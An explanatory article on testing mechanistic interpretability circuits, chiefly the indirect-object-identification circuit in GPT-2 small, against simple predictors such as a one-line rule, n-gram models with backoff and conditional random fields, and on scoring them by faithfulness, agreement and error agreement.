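# Testing mechanistic explanations of neural networks against simple statistical models

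## Two ways to account for a model's outputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internals of neural networks. It usually produces mechanistic explanations, which describe how specific internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. A simple predictor can also account for the same behaviour. This is a statistical model or rule that predicts the network's outputs from its inputs alone. A simple predictor is usually easy to build, and on some tasks it predicts about as well as the mechanistic explanation does. Its score is therefore a natural baseline, which a more elaborate account ought to beat.

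Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They use "behavioural interpretability" for studying a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, and "mechanistic interpretability" for examining the computations in between. Everyday use of "mechanistic" is looser. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four senses of the word, one of which covers all research on interpreting AI. In the narrow technical sense, a researcher must claim that some intermediate state of the network causes the output. Correlations between internal activity and outputs do not meet this requirement, and neither does any amount of input-output testing.

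### What happens inside a language model

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a sentence, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still study it because they can examine its individual parts. The model represents each token of text as a list of 768 numbers and updates these lists in 12 successive layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it distributes a fixed total weight over that position and the earlier ones, combines information from them in proportion to their weights, and adds the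 result to the list at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when it puts much of its weight there. The MLP transforms the list at each position separately.

All these components add their outputs to the same running lists. As Barez and colleagues explain, the state at any layer is the initial lists plus everything the heads and MLPs have added since, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest in place. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score per token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

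### Indirect object identification and its circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a mechanistic explanation. It studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The subject, John, is named twice, and the indirect object, Mary, only once. The researchers generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names, with either name first. On 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56. Because probability grows exponentially with the logit, a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

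A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit containing 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They say these heads together carry out a short algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) lists the heads by group, and the table gives the number of heads in each group and what they do in the example sentence.

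| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the text and turn the name movers away from "John" |
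| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the text and raise her logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly idle; copy "Mary" when the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced one head's activations, along chosen paths only, with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit gap fell. Three late heads, the name movers, mattered most for the right answer. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. In a separate check of what these heads copy, the name a head read was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that shape the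 name movers' attention and found the S-inhibition heads. From those, they worked back to the heads that detect the repetition.

### Checking a circuit by ablation

Researchers test a mechanistic explanation by intervening on the model. They keep the input the same, set one component to a different value and measure the change in the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) places this procedure at the centre of causal interpretability. Ablation is a type of intervention in which the new value removes what the component was contributing. That value can be zero, the component's average value over many inputs, or its value on some other input.

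Wang and colleagues found that replacing a component's output with zeros gave noisy results in practice, perhaps because later components depend on its usual average output, so they used averages instead. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, because every such sentence repeats one. They therefore averaged over sentences from the same template with three different names, which preserves the grammar but removes the repetition.

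They tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit preserves the full model's outputs or task score when everything outside it is ablated. They ablated every attention head outside the circuit but left the MLPs running. The circuit's logit gap was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the score. This figure depends on the ablation method. Zhang and colleagues scored the same 26 heads on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. Zhang's group got 0.956 when ablating with averages, but 0.644 when using values from individual three-name sentences.

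Faithfulness alone is also an easy test to pass. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26 heads did. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model at once, the logit gap dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads that the cruder circuit omits took over the copying. They therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep similar scores when the same heads are removed from both, and minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the score. Each of the 26 heads did, though some by as little as 1%. Completeness held for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two scores as much as 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's original score of 3.56.

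### A rule of one line

A simple predictor for the same task answers with the name that occurs once. It doesn't refer to heads, layers or activations, and a child could apply it by hand.

One can compare the rule with the circuit by measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which an account gives the same answer as the model, right or wrong. The rule is correct on every IOI prompt by construction, so it agrees with GPT-2 small exactly as often as GPT-2 small is right. Zhang and colleagues counted 884 errors by the model in 100,000 prompts, which gives the rule 99.1% agreement. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, their results work out to 99.1% for the one-line rule and 98.6% for the circuit of 26 attention heads, though neither does well on the few prompts that the model gets wrong.

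The rule succeeds partly because these figures come from a forced choice between the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts freely, and it produced the right name only 79.7% of the time. Of the 61 failures, 42 fell on the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", a pattern the rule does not predict. Even in the original experiments, the model gave the right name an average probability of just 49%, with the rest going to other tokens.

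Still, on the forced choice the two accounts predict about equally well. What, then, has the circuit explained?

One reply is that the rule and the circuit don't compete, because the rule is a one-line summary of the algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to the circuit. The rule describes what GPT-2 small computes, and the circuit describes how. That is fair, but it changes what counts as evidence. A faithfulness score shows that the retained heads, together with the MLPs, are enough to do most of the task. It does not show that each group of heads does the job listed in the table. Matching the model's outputs is little evidence for that claim, since the rule also matches them and has no heads.

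Better evidence comes from interventions on the signals between the groups. Wang and colleagues fed the model altered S-inhibition outputs. When these outputs carried the wrong position for the first "John" but the right name, the average logit gap went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". With the right position and the wrong name, the gap shrank to 1.77, and the model still favoured "Mary". The model therefore avoids the repeated name largely by its position in the sentence, which the rule alone does not reveal.

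There is also direct evidence that models can give nearly the same answers by different mechanisms, which a predictor fitted to those answers could hardly distinguish. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. A single attention head carried the answer to a task in one run, while five were needed in another, although the two runs were almost equally accurate (99% and 97%). Heads count as carrying the answer here if copying their outputs from a second prompt makes the model give the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Two other models, both trained to follow instructions, recalled facts with 100% accuracy, yet one had a circuit of exactly two heads and the other exactly three.

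The explanatory surplus of a mechanistic explanation is what it adds beyond the best simple predictor of the same behaviour. For the IOI circuit, the surplus on forced-choice agreement is zero or slightly negative, so anything the circuit adds must be something other than better agreement on that measure.

### Other simple predictors, and a finer measure

Few behaviours reduce to a rule as neat as the one for IOI, and researchers then turn to general-purpose statistical models.

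An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. With n = 3, it uses the last two words. To estimate the probability of "Mary" after "drink to", it divides the number of times "drink to Mary" occurs in a body of text by the number of times "drink to" occurs. This model is useless on IOI because the names lie too far back, so its prediction is the same whoever went to the store. On ordinary text, where the next word depends heavily on the last few, it is a more serious alternative to a mechanistic explanation.

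A conditional random field (CRF) suits tasks whose output is a sequence of labels, such as a part of speech for each word. It scores a whole label sequence by adding weighted features of the input and of neighbouring labels. For "the old man", the score of the sequence determiner-adjective-noun is the sum of a weight for each pairing of word and label, a weight for an adjective after a determiner, and a weight for a noun after an adjective. The CRF then converts the scores of all possible sequences into probabilities.

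A lookup table is a stored list that gives one output for each input or input fragment. Its size depends on what one looks up. A table of IOI prompts would need 297,000 entries to cover the names, their order and the templates, even if the places and objects never changed. A table of name patterns needs only two entries, which restate the one-line rule: if the final name repeats the first, answer with the second, and if it repeats the second, answer with the first.

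Agreement registers only the top answer, and two accounts can name the same token while spreading their probabilities very differently. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. For each possible token, take the model's probability, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the predictor's, and add up the results:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token)),

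where P is the model and Q the predictor. Suppose that only three continuations are possible. The model gives "Mary" 0.5, "the" 0.4 and "John" 0.1, and the predictor gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both put "Mary" first, so they agree. The three terms are 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.091, 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.277 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069, and the divergence is 0.117. Identical distributions would give zero.

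The order of the two distributions matters, so exchanging P and Q gives 0.109 for the same numbers. The divergence is infinite if the predictor assigns zero probability to a token that the model gives some probability. This happens when the one-line rule puts all its probability on one name, so the rule must give other tokens some probability before KL divergence can score it. Circuit researchers also use KL divergence. ACDC, an automated method that Zhang and colleagues tested, deletes a connection if doing so raises the divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold.

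### Where the habit of simple baselines comes from

Language researchers were making such comparisons before anyone published a circuit for IOI. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of one large dataset correctly, while always choosing the most common label scored 34%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels, such as the word "nobody", which tended to mark a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label score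 on six. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that such classifiers also reach high accuracy on hypotheses written by language models. Researchers raised a similar doubt about probes, the small classifiers they train to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. A probe may succeed because the network encodes the property, or because the probe has memorised which words go with which label. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task that gives every word a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its nearly identical accuracy on real parts of speech was much better evidence about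 what the network encodes. More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports its probes' margin over control probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

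## Choosing and fitting the simple predictor

The right simple predictor depends on what the mechanistic explanation claims to explain. A circuit that picks one of two names needs a different predictor from a circuit that helps continue any English sentence. The table pairs common kinds of claim with predictors that take the same sort of input and give the same sort of output.

| Claim | Simple predictor | Data it needs |
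|---|---|---|
| A circuit performs a narrow task | The most common answer, or a rule that solves the task | At most a count of the answers |
| Certain components predict the next word of ordinary text | n-gram model | Word-sequence counts |
| A neuron responds to a certain kind of word | Table of the neuron's average activation for each token | Activations on sample text |
| A circuit labels every word in a sentence | CRF | Sentences with labels |
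| A model decides cases described by a list of fields | Nearest neighbour, or a small decision tree | Cases with the model's decisions |

On a narrow task, a constant answer shows how much agreement a predictor can reach without solving the task. Always choosing the first name in an IOI prompt agrees with GPT-2 small about half the time, because the correct name comes first in about half the prompts. A rule that solves the task is a stronger baseline, but only if the model is good at the task. Zhang and colleagues also tested a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions by naming the next argument in the function's list. The model chose the wrong argument on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts, so a rule that always gives the right one agrees with it only 64.6% of the time. By their figures, the eight-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand does slightly worse,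 agreeing on 62.5% under average ablation. Both miss more than a third of the model's answers. A better simple predictor for this task would have to predict which wrong arguments the model tends to choose.

The choice of baseline can matter a lot when a model makes decisions from a list of fields. A nearest-neighbour predictor copies the decision from the most similar known case, and a decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the fields. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow hidden decision trees, for example about whether to buy a car, and gave every predictor the same ten example decisions. On models that had not learned to explain themselves, nearest neighbour correctly predicted 65.1% of the remaining decisions. A large language model that read the ten examples and guessed the rule got 75.0%, and a vote among decision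 trees that fitted the examples got 77.1%. With information from the best interpretability tool, the large language model reached 79.7%.

The tool is therefore 14.6 points better than nearest neighbour but only 2.6 points better than the vote among trees, and the error margins of the tool and the vote overlap. The trees had an unusual advantage, however, because that predictor was given the form of the hidden rule. *How to train your model organism* (2026) follows the same protocol and uses baselines of this kind as the minimum that an interpretability tool should beat. Explanatory surplus depends on the best simple predictor, so several are worth trying.

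### N-gram models and backoff

With the last n − 1 words as the context, the basic n-gram estimate is

P(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context).

This gives zero to any word that never followed the context in the counted text, and it gives nothing at all if the context never occurred. Backoff deals with both problems by dropping the earliest word of the context and trying again. Brants and colleagues introduced a popular version in 2007 under the name Stupid Backoff:

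S(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context), if the sequence occurs;

S(word | context) = 0.4 × S(word | shorter context), if it doesn't.

If no context remains, the score is the word's share of all words in the text. The weight of 0.4 is a fixed setting that works well in practice, according to the study site 1cademy. Suppose that a text of a million words contains these invented counts:

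| Next word | After "old dog" | After "dog" | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| barked | 8 | 120 | 150 |
| slept | 7 | 40 | 900 |
| ran | 5 | 60 | 1,200 |
| wagged | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| sang | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All words | 20 | 400 | 1,000,000 |

A trigram model (n = 3) gives "barked" after "old dog" a score of 8/20 = 0.4. "Wagged" never follows "old dog", so the model backs off to "dog" and gives it 0.4 × 80/400 = 0.08. "Sang" never follows "dog" either, so the model backs off twice and gives it 0.4 × 0.4 × 50/1,000,000 = 0.000008. If the text doesn't contain "purple dog", every word after "purple dog" gets 0.4 times its score after "dog", and "barked" has the highest score, 0.12.

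These scores are good enough for ranking words, but they are not probabilities. The scores of the three verbs seen after "old dog" already add up to 1, and the other words' scores push the total above 1. Calculating a KL divergence requires true probabilities with no zeros. *Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes absolute discounting, which subtracts a fixed amount from each observed count and redistributes the freed probability. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the three counts frees 1.5/20 = 0.075. If the model redistributes this according to the counts after "dog", "wagged", which was not seen after "old dog", gets 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.015, and "barked" ends up with 7.5/20 + 0.075 × 0.3 = 0.3975. "Sang" stays at zero until the model discounts the counts after "dog" in the same way.

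The details of the backoff rule can also change which word ranks first. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses a rule without the 0.4 factor. It finds the longest ending of the context that occurs in the training text and uses the unadjusted counts of the words that follow it, so a word that never followed that ending can't rank first. Stupid Backoff can rank such a word first if many different words follow the longer context and one word is clearly the most common after the shorter one.

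A bigger risk is concluding that the simple predictor's context is too short when the predictor is actually poorly fitted. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested how well different methods recovered artificial n-gram models from 50,000 training strings. When the probabilities after each context were arbitrary, counting worked best. With six-grams over 16 symbols, the best counting method had a KL divergence of 50.35 from the true model, compared with 90.01 for a small neural network that read the same five previous symbols. The small network did better when similar contexts had similar continuations, as they do in natural language. With 12-grams over 256 symbols, its divergence was 11.20, compared with 89.90 for the counting method, although both saw the same 11 previous symbols. So a language model may still be using only the last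 few words even if a count-based n-gram model fails to match it. Fitting a small neural n-gram model as a second baseline can check this, though it is harder to read than a table of counts.

### Conditional random fields

Neighbouring labels, which a CRF takes into account, can change the right answer. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) gives the example of "New York", which is a location, although "New York Times" is an organisation. In the most common type, the linear-chain CRF, each label interacts directly only with the labels next to it. The probability of a label sequence y for a sentence x is

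P(y | x) = exp(Σₜ Σₖ θₖ fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ)) / Z(x).

Here t runs over the positions in the sentence. Each feature fₖ is usually 1 if some condition holds, such as "this word is 'fish' and its label is verb", and 0 otherwise. The weight θₖ sets how strongly that feature counts, and xₜ stands for whatever parts of the sentence the features at position t use. Z(x) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible label sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

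In the sentence "People fish", each word can be labeled a noun or a verb. Suppose the weights are 2 for "people" as a noun, 1 for "fish" as a noun, 0.5 for "fish" as a verb, 1.5 for a verb after a noun, and 0 for everything else.

| Labels | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun, noun | 2 + 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.25 |
| noun, verb | 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4 | 54.60 | 0.69 |
| verb, noun | 1 | 2.72 | 0.03 |
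| verb, verb | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.02 |

Z is 79.05. The weights for "fish" alone would make it a noun, but the weight for a verb after a noun raises the total probability that it is a verb to 0.71. A sentence of 20 words with two labels has over a million possible label sequences, but the standard forward-backward algorithm calculates Z without listing them.

The CRF's strength as a baseline depends mostly on its features. If the only feature is each word's identity, the CRF has little basis for labelling names that were missing from its training data. Capitals, prefixes, suffixes, neighbouring words and lists of known places help with those. However, the CRF must not use information that GPT-2 lacks. GPT-2's activations at a word never depend on later words, but a CRF that labels the whole sentence at once does use them, even if every feature uses only the current word, because the labels influence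 each other in both directions. To compare the CRF with GPT-2's labelling of a particular word, one should give the CRF the sentence only up to that word.

Many successful labelling systems put a CRF on top of a neural network that supplies the features. *AIN* (2020) describes one widely used type, the BiLSTM-CRF. Such a system is not a simple predictor, because the network does most of the computation.

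No one appears to have published a comparison between a conditional random field (CRF) and a circuit, though suitable circuits exist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, extracts a part-of-speech circuit from GPT-2 and compares its internal representations with those the model uses to predict certain groups of next tokens. A CRF fitted to the same part-of-speech labels would show how much of the circuit's output can be predicted from the words and a few weights. In *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017), a neural network produces the weights of a CRF for each input, and the CRF makes the prediction, so the CRF is itself the explanation and there is no circuit to compare it with.

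### The Probabilistic Transformer

A CRF can also be similar to the networks it might be compared with. *Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) starts from a CRF for sentence structure and arrives at calculations that closely resemble those of a transformer, the design that GPT-2 and most other language models use.

The CRF gives every word a hidden label and a pointer to another word in the sentence, its grammatical head. In "John gave a drink", the head of "drink" is "gave". One table of weights scores each pairing of a word with a label, and a second scores each pairing of a word's label with its head's label. The model learns weights that make the labels and pointers useful for some task, such as guessing masked words, without being given the correct labels or pointers.

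Calculating the exact probabilities would take too long, so Wu and Tu use an approximation called mean-field inference. It begins with a probability distribution over labels for each word, based on that word alone. From these it works out how likely each other word is to be the head. It then revises each word's label distribution using the labels of its likely heads and dependents, and repeats both steps several times. With the weights arranged in suitable matrices, the core of one round is

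softmax(QKᵀ / λ) V.

Attention in a transformer is softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V. In both formulas, Q, K and V are arrays computed from the current numbers for each word, and softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. The constants λ and √d only scale the scores. So the distribution over heads corresponds to attention weights, and the label distributions correspond to the lists of numbers that a transformer updates at each layer. The formulas otherwise differ only in that a word can't be its own head.

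The rest of the model also differs from a transformer in that it has no MLPs, uses the same weights in every round, and makes K and V identical. The derivation also assumes that a pair of words gets the same score if they swap the roles of head and dependent. The model still performs well on small datasets, often with a fifth to a half of the transformer's parameters. On part-of-speech tagging of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text, it scored 96.29% against 96.44% for a transformer. It was slightly better at recognizing named entities, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed names and false alarms) of 75.47 against 74.02. It was worse at guessing masked words on both datasets, and it fell further behind on larger ones.

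These results show that attention-like calculations can arise from a CRF, but not that a trained transformer performs CRF inference. Wu and Tu warn against using their model directly to interpret a transformer. They point out that a transformer may perform worse if it is forced to use identical weights for K and V, as their model does. Their experiments also compare task accuracy, and two models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. The resemblance isn't unique to transformers, either. *AIN* applies mean-field inference to ordinary linear-chain CRFs and obtains a recurrent network, an older design that applies the same step repeatedly.

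CRFs vary widely in complexity, which matters when choosing a baseline. A linear-chain CRF with a few thousand readable features is a simple predictor, but a Probabilistic Transformer with hundreds of hidden labels, which is also a CRF, needs about as much explaining as the network it would be compared with.

### Fitting to the corpus or to the model

We can fit a simple predictor to the language model's training text or to the language model's outputs. Suppose the invented dog counts come from the training text, but the language model most often continues "old dog" with "slept". A trigram model fitted to the training text predicts "barked", while one fitted to the language model's outputs predicts "slept".

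A corpus fit tests whether the model's behaviour follows from simple statistics of its training data. The predictor uses no information about the model's answers, so high agreement is hard to dismiss as overfitting. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) fitted its n-gram models this way, counting sequences of one to five words in each model's own training corpus and scoring unseen sequences with Stupid Backoff. If the counts came from other text, a poor match might only mean that the two bodies of text differ. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so a corpus fit for GPT-2 small has to use a substitute such as OpenWebText, a public imitation.

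Fitting the predictor to the model's outputs tests whether a predictor of that form can reproduce the model's behaviour at all, regardless of where the behaviour comes from. This usually makes for a fairer comparison with a circuit, because circuit searches also use the model's outputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues set aside 13,000 IOI prompts for automated searches, and a simple predictor could be fitted to the model's output distributions on the same prompts.

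For labelling tasks, the corresponding choice is between training on human labels and training on the model's labels. A CRF trained on human labels learns to give the right answer, so it will not reproduce any consistent mistake the model makes. *One Model to Recognize Them All* (2020) shows how to fit a CRF to another labelling system instead. The CRF learns to match the system's probability for each label at each word, like the 0.71 for "fish" as a verb in the example above. Copying only the system's single best label sequence would discard its confidence in each label. The paper's CRFs get their features from neural networks, but the same method would work with hand-written features.

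Both fits can be worth doing. If the output fit succeeds and the corpus fit fails, the behaviour is simple but doesn't copy those corpus statistics, so its origin is still an open question. If the corpus fit succeeds, a circuit for the same behaviour may well store and apply those statistics. That would still be worth knowing, but the circuit's high faithfulness would no longer be a reason to think the model does anything more sophisticated.

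### Making the comparison fair

The simple predictor and the circuit should be tested on the same prompts with the same possible answers. If one chooses between two names and the other chooses from the whole vocabulary, their agreement scores aren't comparable. They should also learn from the same number of examples. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, set a ten-example limit for all their predictors.

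Size is harder to match, so it is best to state it for both the mechanistic explanation and the simple predictor. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit contain about 5 million weights, and the MLPs that stay active alongside them contain another 57 million. The one-line rule has no fitted numbers. An n-gram model is simple in form but can be enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word contexts. Michaelov and colleagues looked up n-gram counts in indexes of entire training corpora.

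Zhang and colleagues give a good example of controlling for size. They added 63 components, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, to the IOI circuit. On new prompts, the share of GPT-2 small's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. A larger circuit might do better just because of its size, so they also tried random additions with the same structure, which reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%. They then tested a much simpler change, which was to add a single number to the repeated name's score in the original circuit. They chose this number so that the circuit matched the model's correct answers as often as the enlarged circuit did. This version reproduced 20.4% of the errors. Neither size nor a general bias towards the wrong name can therefore account for most of the improvement.

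Both accounts also need testing on data not used to build them. Zhang and colleagues used separate prompts for finding circuits, adjusting settings and final testing. They also separated the prompts that supply replacement values for ablation. For n-gram models, the test text should also be absent from the language model's training data. Otherwise the n-gram model and the language model may agree on a passage only because both have stored it. Michaelov and colleagues searched the training corpora and excluded test items that occurred there.

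Fixing the predictor before looking at the model's answer is just as important. One of Nguyen's backoff rules, fixed in advance, matched a model's top choice 56.7% of the time, but the figure rose to 78.0% when he picked the closest of 378 n-gram rules for each token after seeing the model's output. Nguyen calls the selected rules descriptive, not explanatory, because this method doesn't specify in advance which rule will apply. Some of the gain can also be luck. If ten independent rules each matched the model on 30% of tokens, at least one rule would match on 97% of tokens. A researcher can still choose among many rules if the choice depends only on the input or on a separate set of examples.

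Finally, a predictor's score should be compared with the agreement between two training runs of the same model. Perfect agreement is often unrealistic, because even these runs give somewhat different outputs. The second run uses the same data in a different order or a different random seed. Nguyen trained five copies of a model for this purpose and measured the average distance between their predictions. Michaelov and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that small models gave to the same words. From the 80th training step onwards, they found correlations of at least 0.93 between runs, even when the models had different architectures. If a simple predictor reaches a similar correlation with the model, a more elaborate account can add little on that measure.

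The second run's agreement with the first is a reference point that a predictor can exceed. Each run contains its own noise, so a predictor that captured only what the runs share would match either run better than they match each other. If the noise in the runs is independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.93 between them allows such a predictor to reach √0.93, or about 0.96. A predictor fitted to one run's outputs could score higher still by learning that run's peculiarities. He, Wu and colleagues found that runs with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different numbers of heads, so matching the model only as well as a second run does is not enough to show that a circuit contains the right mechanism.

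## Scoring both accounts against the model's own outputs

Faithfulness on IOI compares average logit gaps, so it can't be used to score the one-line rule, which gives only an answer. Agreement compares answers, so it can be used to score both accounts. It also detects mismatches that an average can hide.

### Faithfulness, agreement and error agreement

Normalised faithfulness places a circuit on a scale with two fixed points:

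F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)).

Here m is the average task score, such as the logit gap, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. F is 0 if the circuit's average equals the empty circuit's, and 1 if it equals the full model's. F can exceed 1 because ablation may remove components that lower the score.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use faithfulness for two goals. Some want to find the parts of a model that help with the task, and others want every part that affects the output, including those that hurt performance. Their benchmark for interpretability methods, *MIB*, therefore has two scores, each of which combines results from circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and 1, where 0 is best,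 so a circuit scores worse if it outperforms the model.

Both scores still depend on averages over prompts. Suppose a model has a logit gap of 4 on nine prompts and −1 on a tenth, which it answers incorrectly. Its average gap is 3.5. A circuit with a gap of 3.8 on the nine prompts and 0.8 on the tenth also averages 3.5, so its faithfulness is 1, even though it gives a different answer to the tenth prompt.

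Agreement counts answers one prompt at a time:

agreement = prompts with the same answer from account and model / all prompts.

Zhang and colleagues calculate this separately for the prompts that the model gets right (correct agreement) and those it gets wrong (error agreement). If e is the model's error rate, the three are related by

agreement = (1 − e) × correct agreement + e × error agreement.

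In the example, agreement is 90%, correct agreement is 100% and error agreement is 0%.

To count towards error agreement, an account must give the same wrong answer as the model. IOI has only one wrong name to choose, but the Python documentation task has 14 possible arguments, and picking a different wrong one counts as a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting how often a circuit gives any wrong answer on these prompts, to distinguish a circuit that makes other mistakes from one that answers correctly.

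The target is the model's answer, even when it is wrong, because the circuit is supposed to explain the model. If the correct answer is "Mary" and GPT-2 small answers "John", a circuit that answers "Mary" does better at the task but is a worse explanation of GPT-2 small. Scoring against the correct answer would reward the circuit for differing from the model.

A circuit is part of one model with fixed weights, and that model produces the same logits every time it is given the same prompt. Something in the network therefore causes each error, and a complete account would include that cause. Differences in errors between two training runs of a model can reasonably be treated as partly noise, which no explanation should have to reproduce.

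Some evaluations leave out the model's errors. One track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether chosen activations encode a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition, and it excludes every example the model gets wrong. High scores on that track are therefore evidence only about how the model produces correct answers.

### Circuits that miss the model's errors

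Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on IOI in GPT-2 small, the Python documentation task, and six model-task pairs from the benchmark, which used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Five of the pairs involved multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge part, and the sixth involved subtraction. They left out addition and a synthetic multiple-choice task because the models made only seven errors on the first and five on the second.

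For IOI, they tested the 26-head circuit and circuits found automatically by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Edge Pruning learns an on-off gate for each connection. All three methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, including on prompts where the model was wrong, so none explicitly favoured correct answers.

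The table shows the results on IOI under two kinds of ablation. Mean ablation replaces activations with their averages, and resampling replaces them with activations from a single other prompt.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean | Correct agreement, mean | Error agreement, mean | Correct agreement, resampling | Error agreement, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
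| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits match 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Faithfulness scores barely reflect this gap. The 26-head circuit scores 0.956 but misses about 85% of the errors.

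Resampling raises error agreement for every circuit, but it also lowers correct agreement. The 26-head circuit now chooses the wrong name on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, so some of its extra matches on errors may come from making more mistakes overall. The problem is clearer in the hand-built circuit for the Python documentation task. Resampling shrinks its gap between correct and error agreement from 41.3 to 8.2 points, but mostly because correct agreement falls from 77.1% to 47.2%, so a small gap is not a good sign in itself.

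Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model's top two logits are closer together on them, so a slight disturbance can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar logit gap. On IOI, the 26-head circuit still matched 94.9% of these correct answers under mean ablation, compared with 14.8% of the errors, so small logit gaps explain little of the difference in agreement. They explain much more on the harder half of ARC. With 2% of Llama's connections, agreement was 80.0% on all the correct answers but only 46.7% on the paired ones, below the 54.9% on errors.

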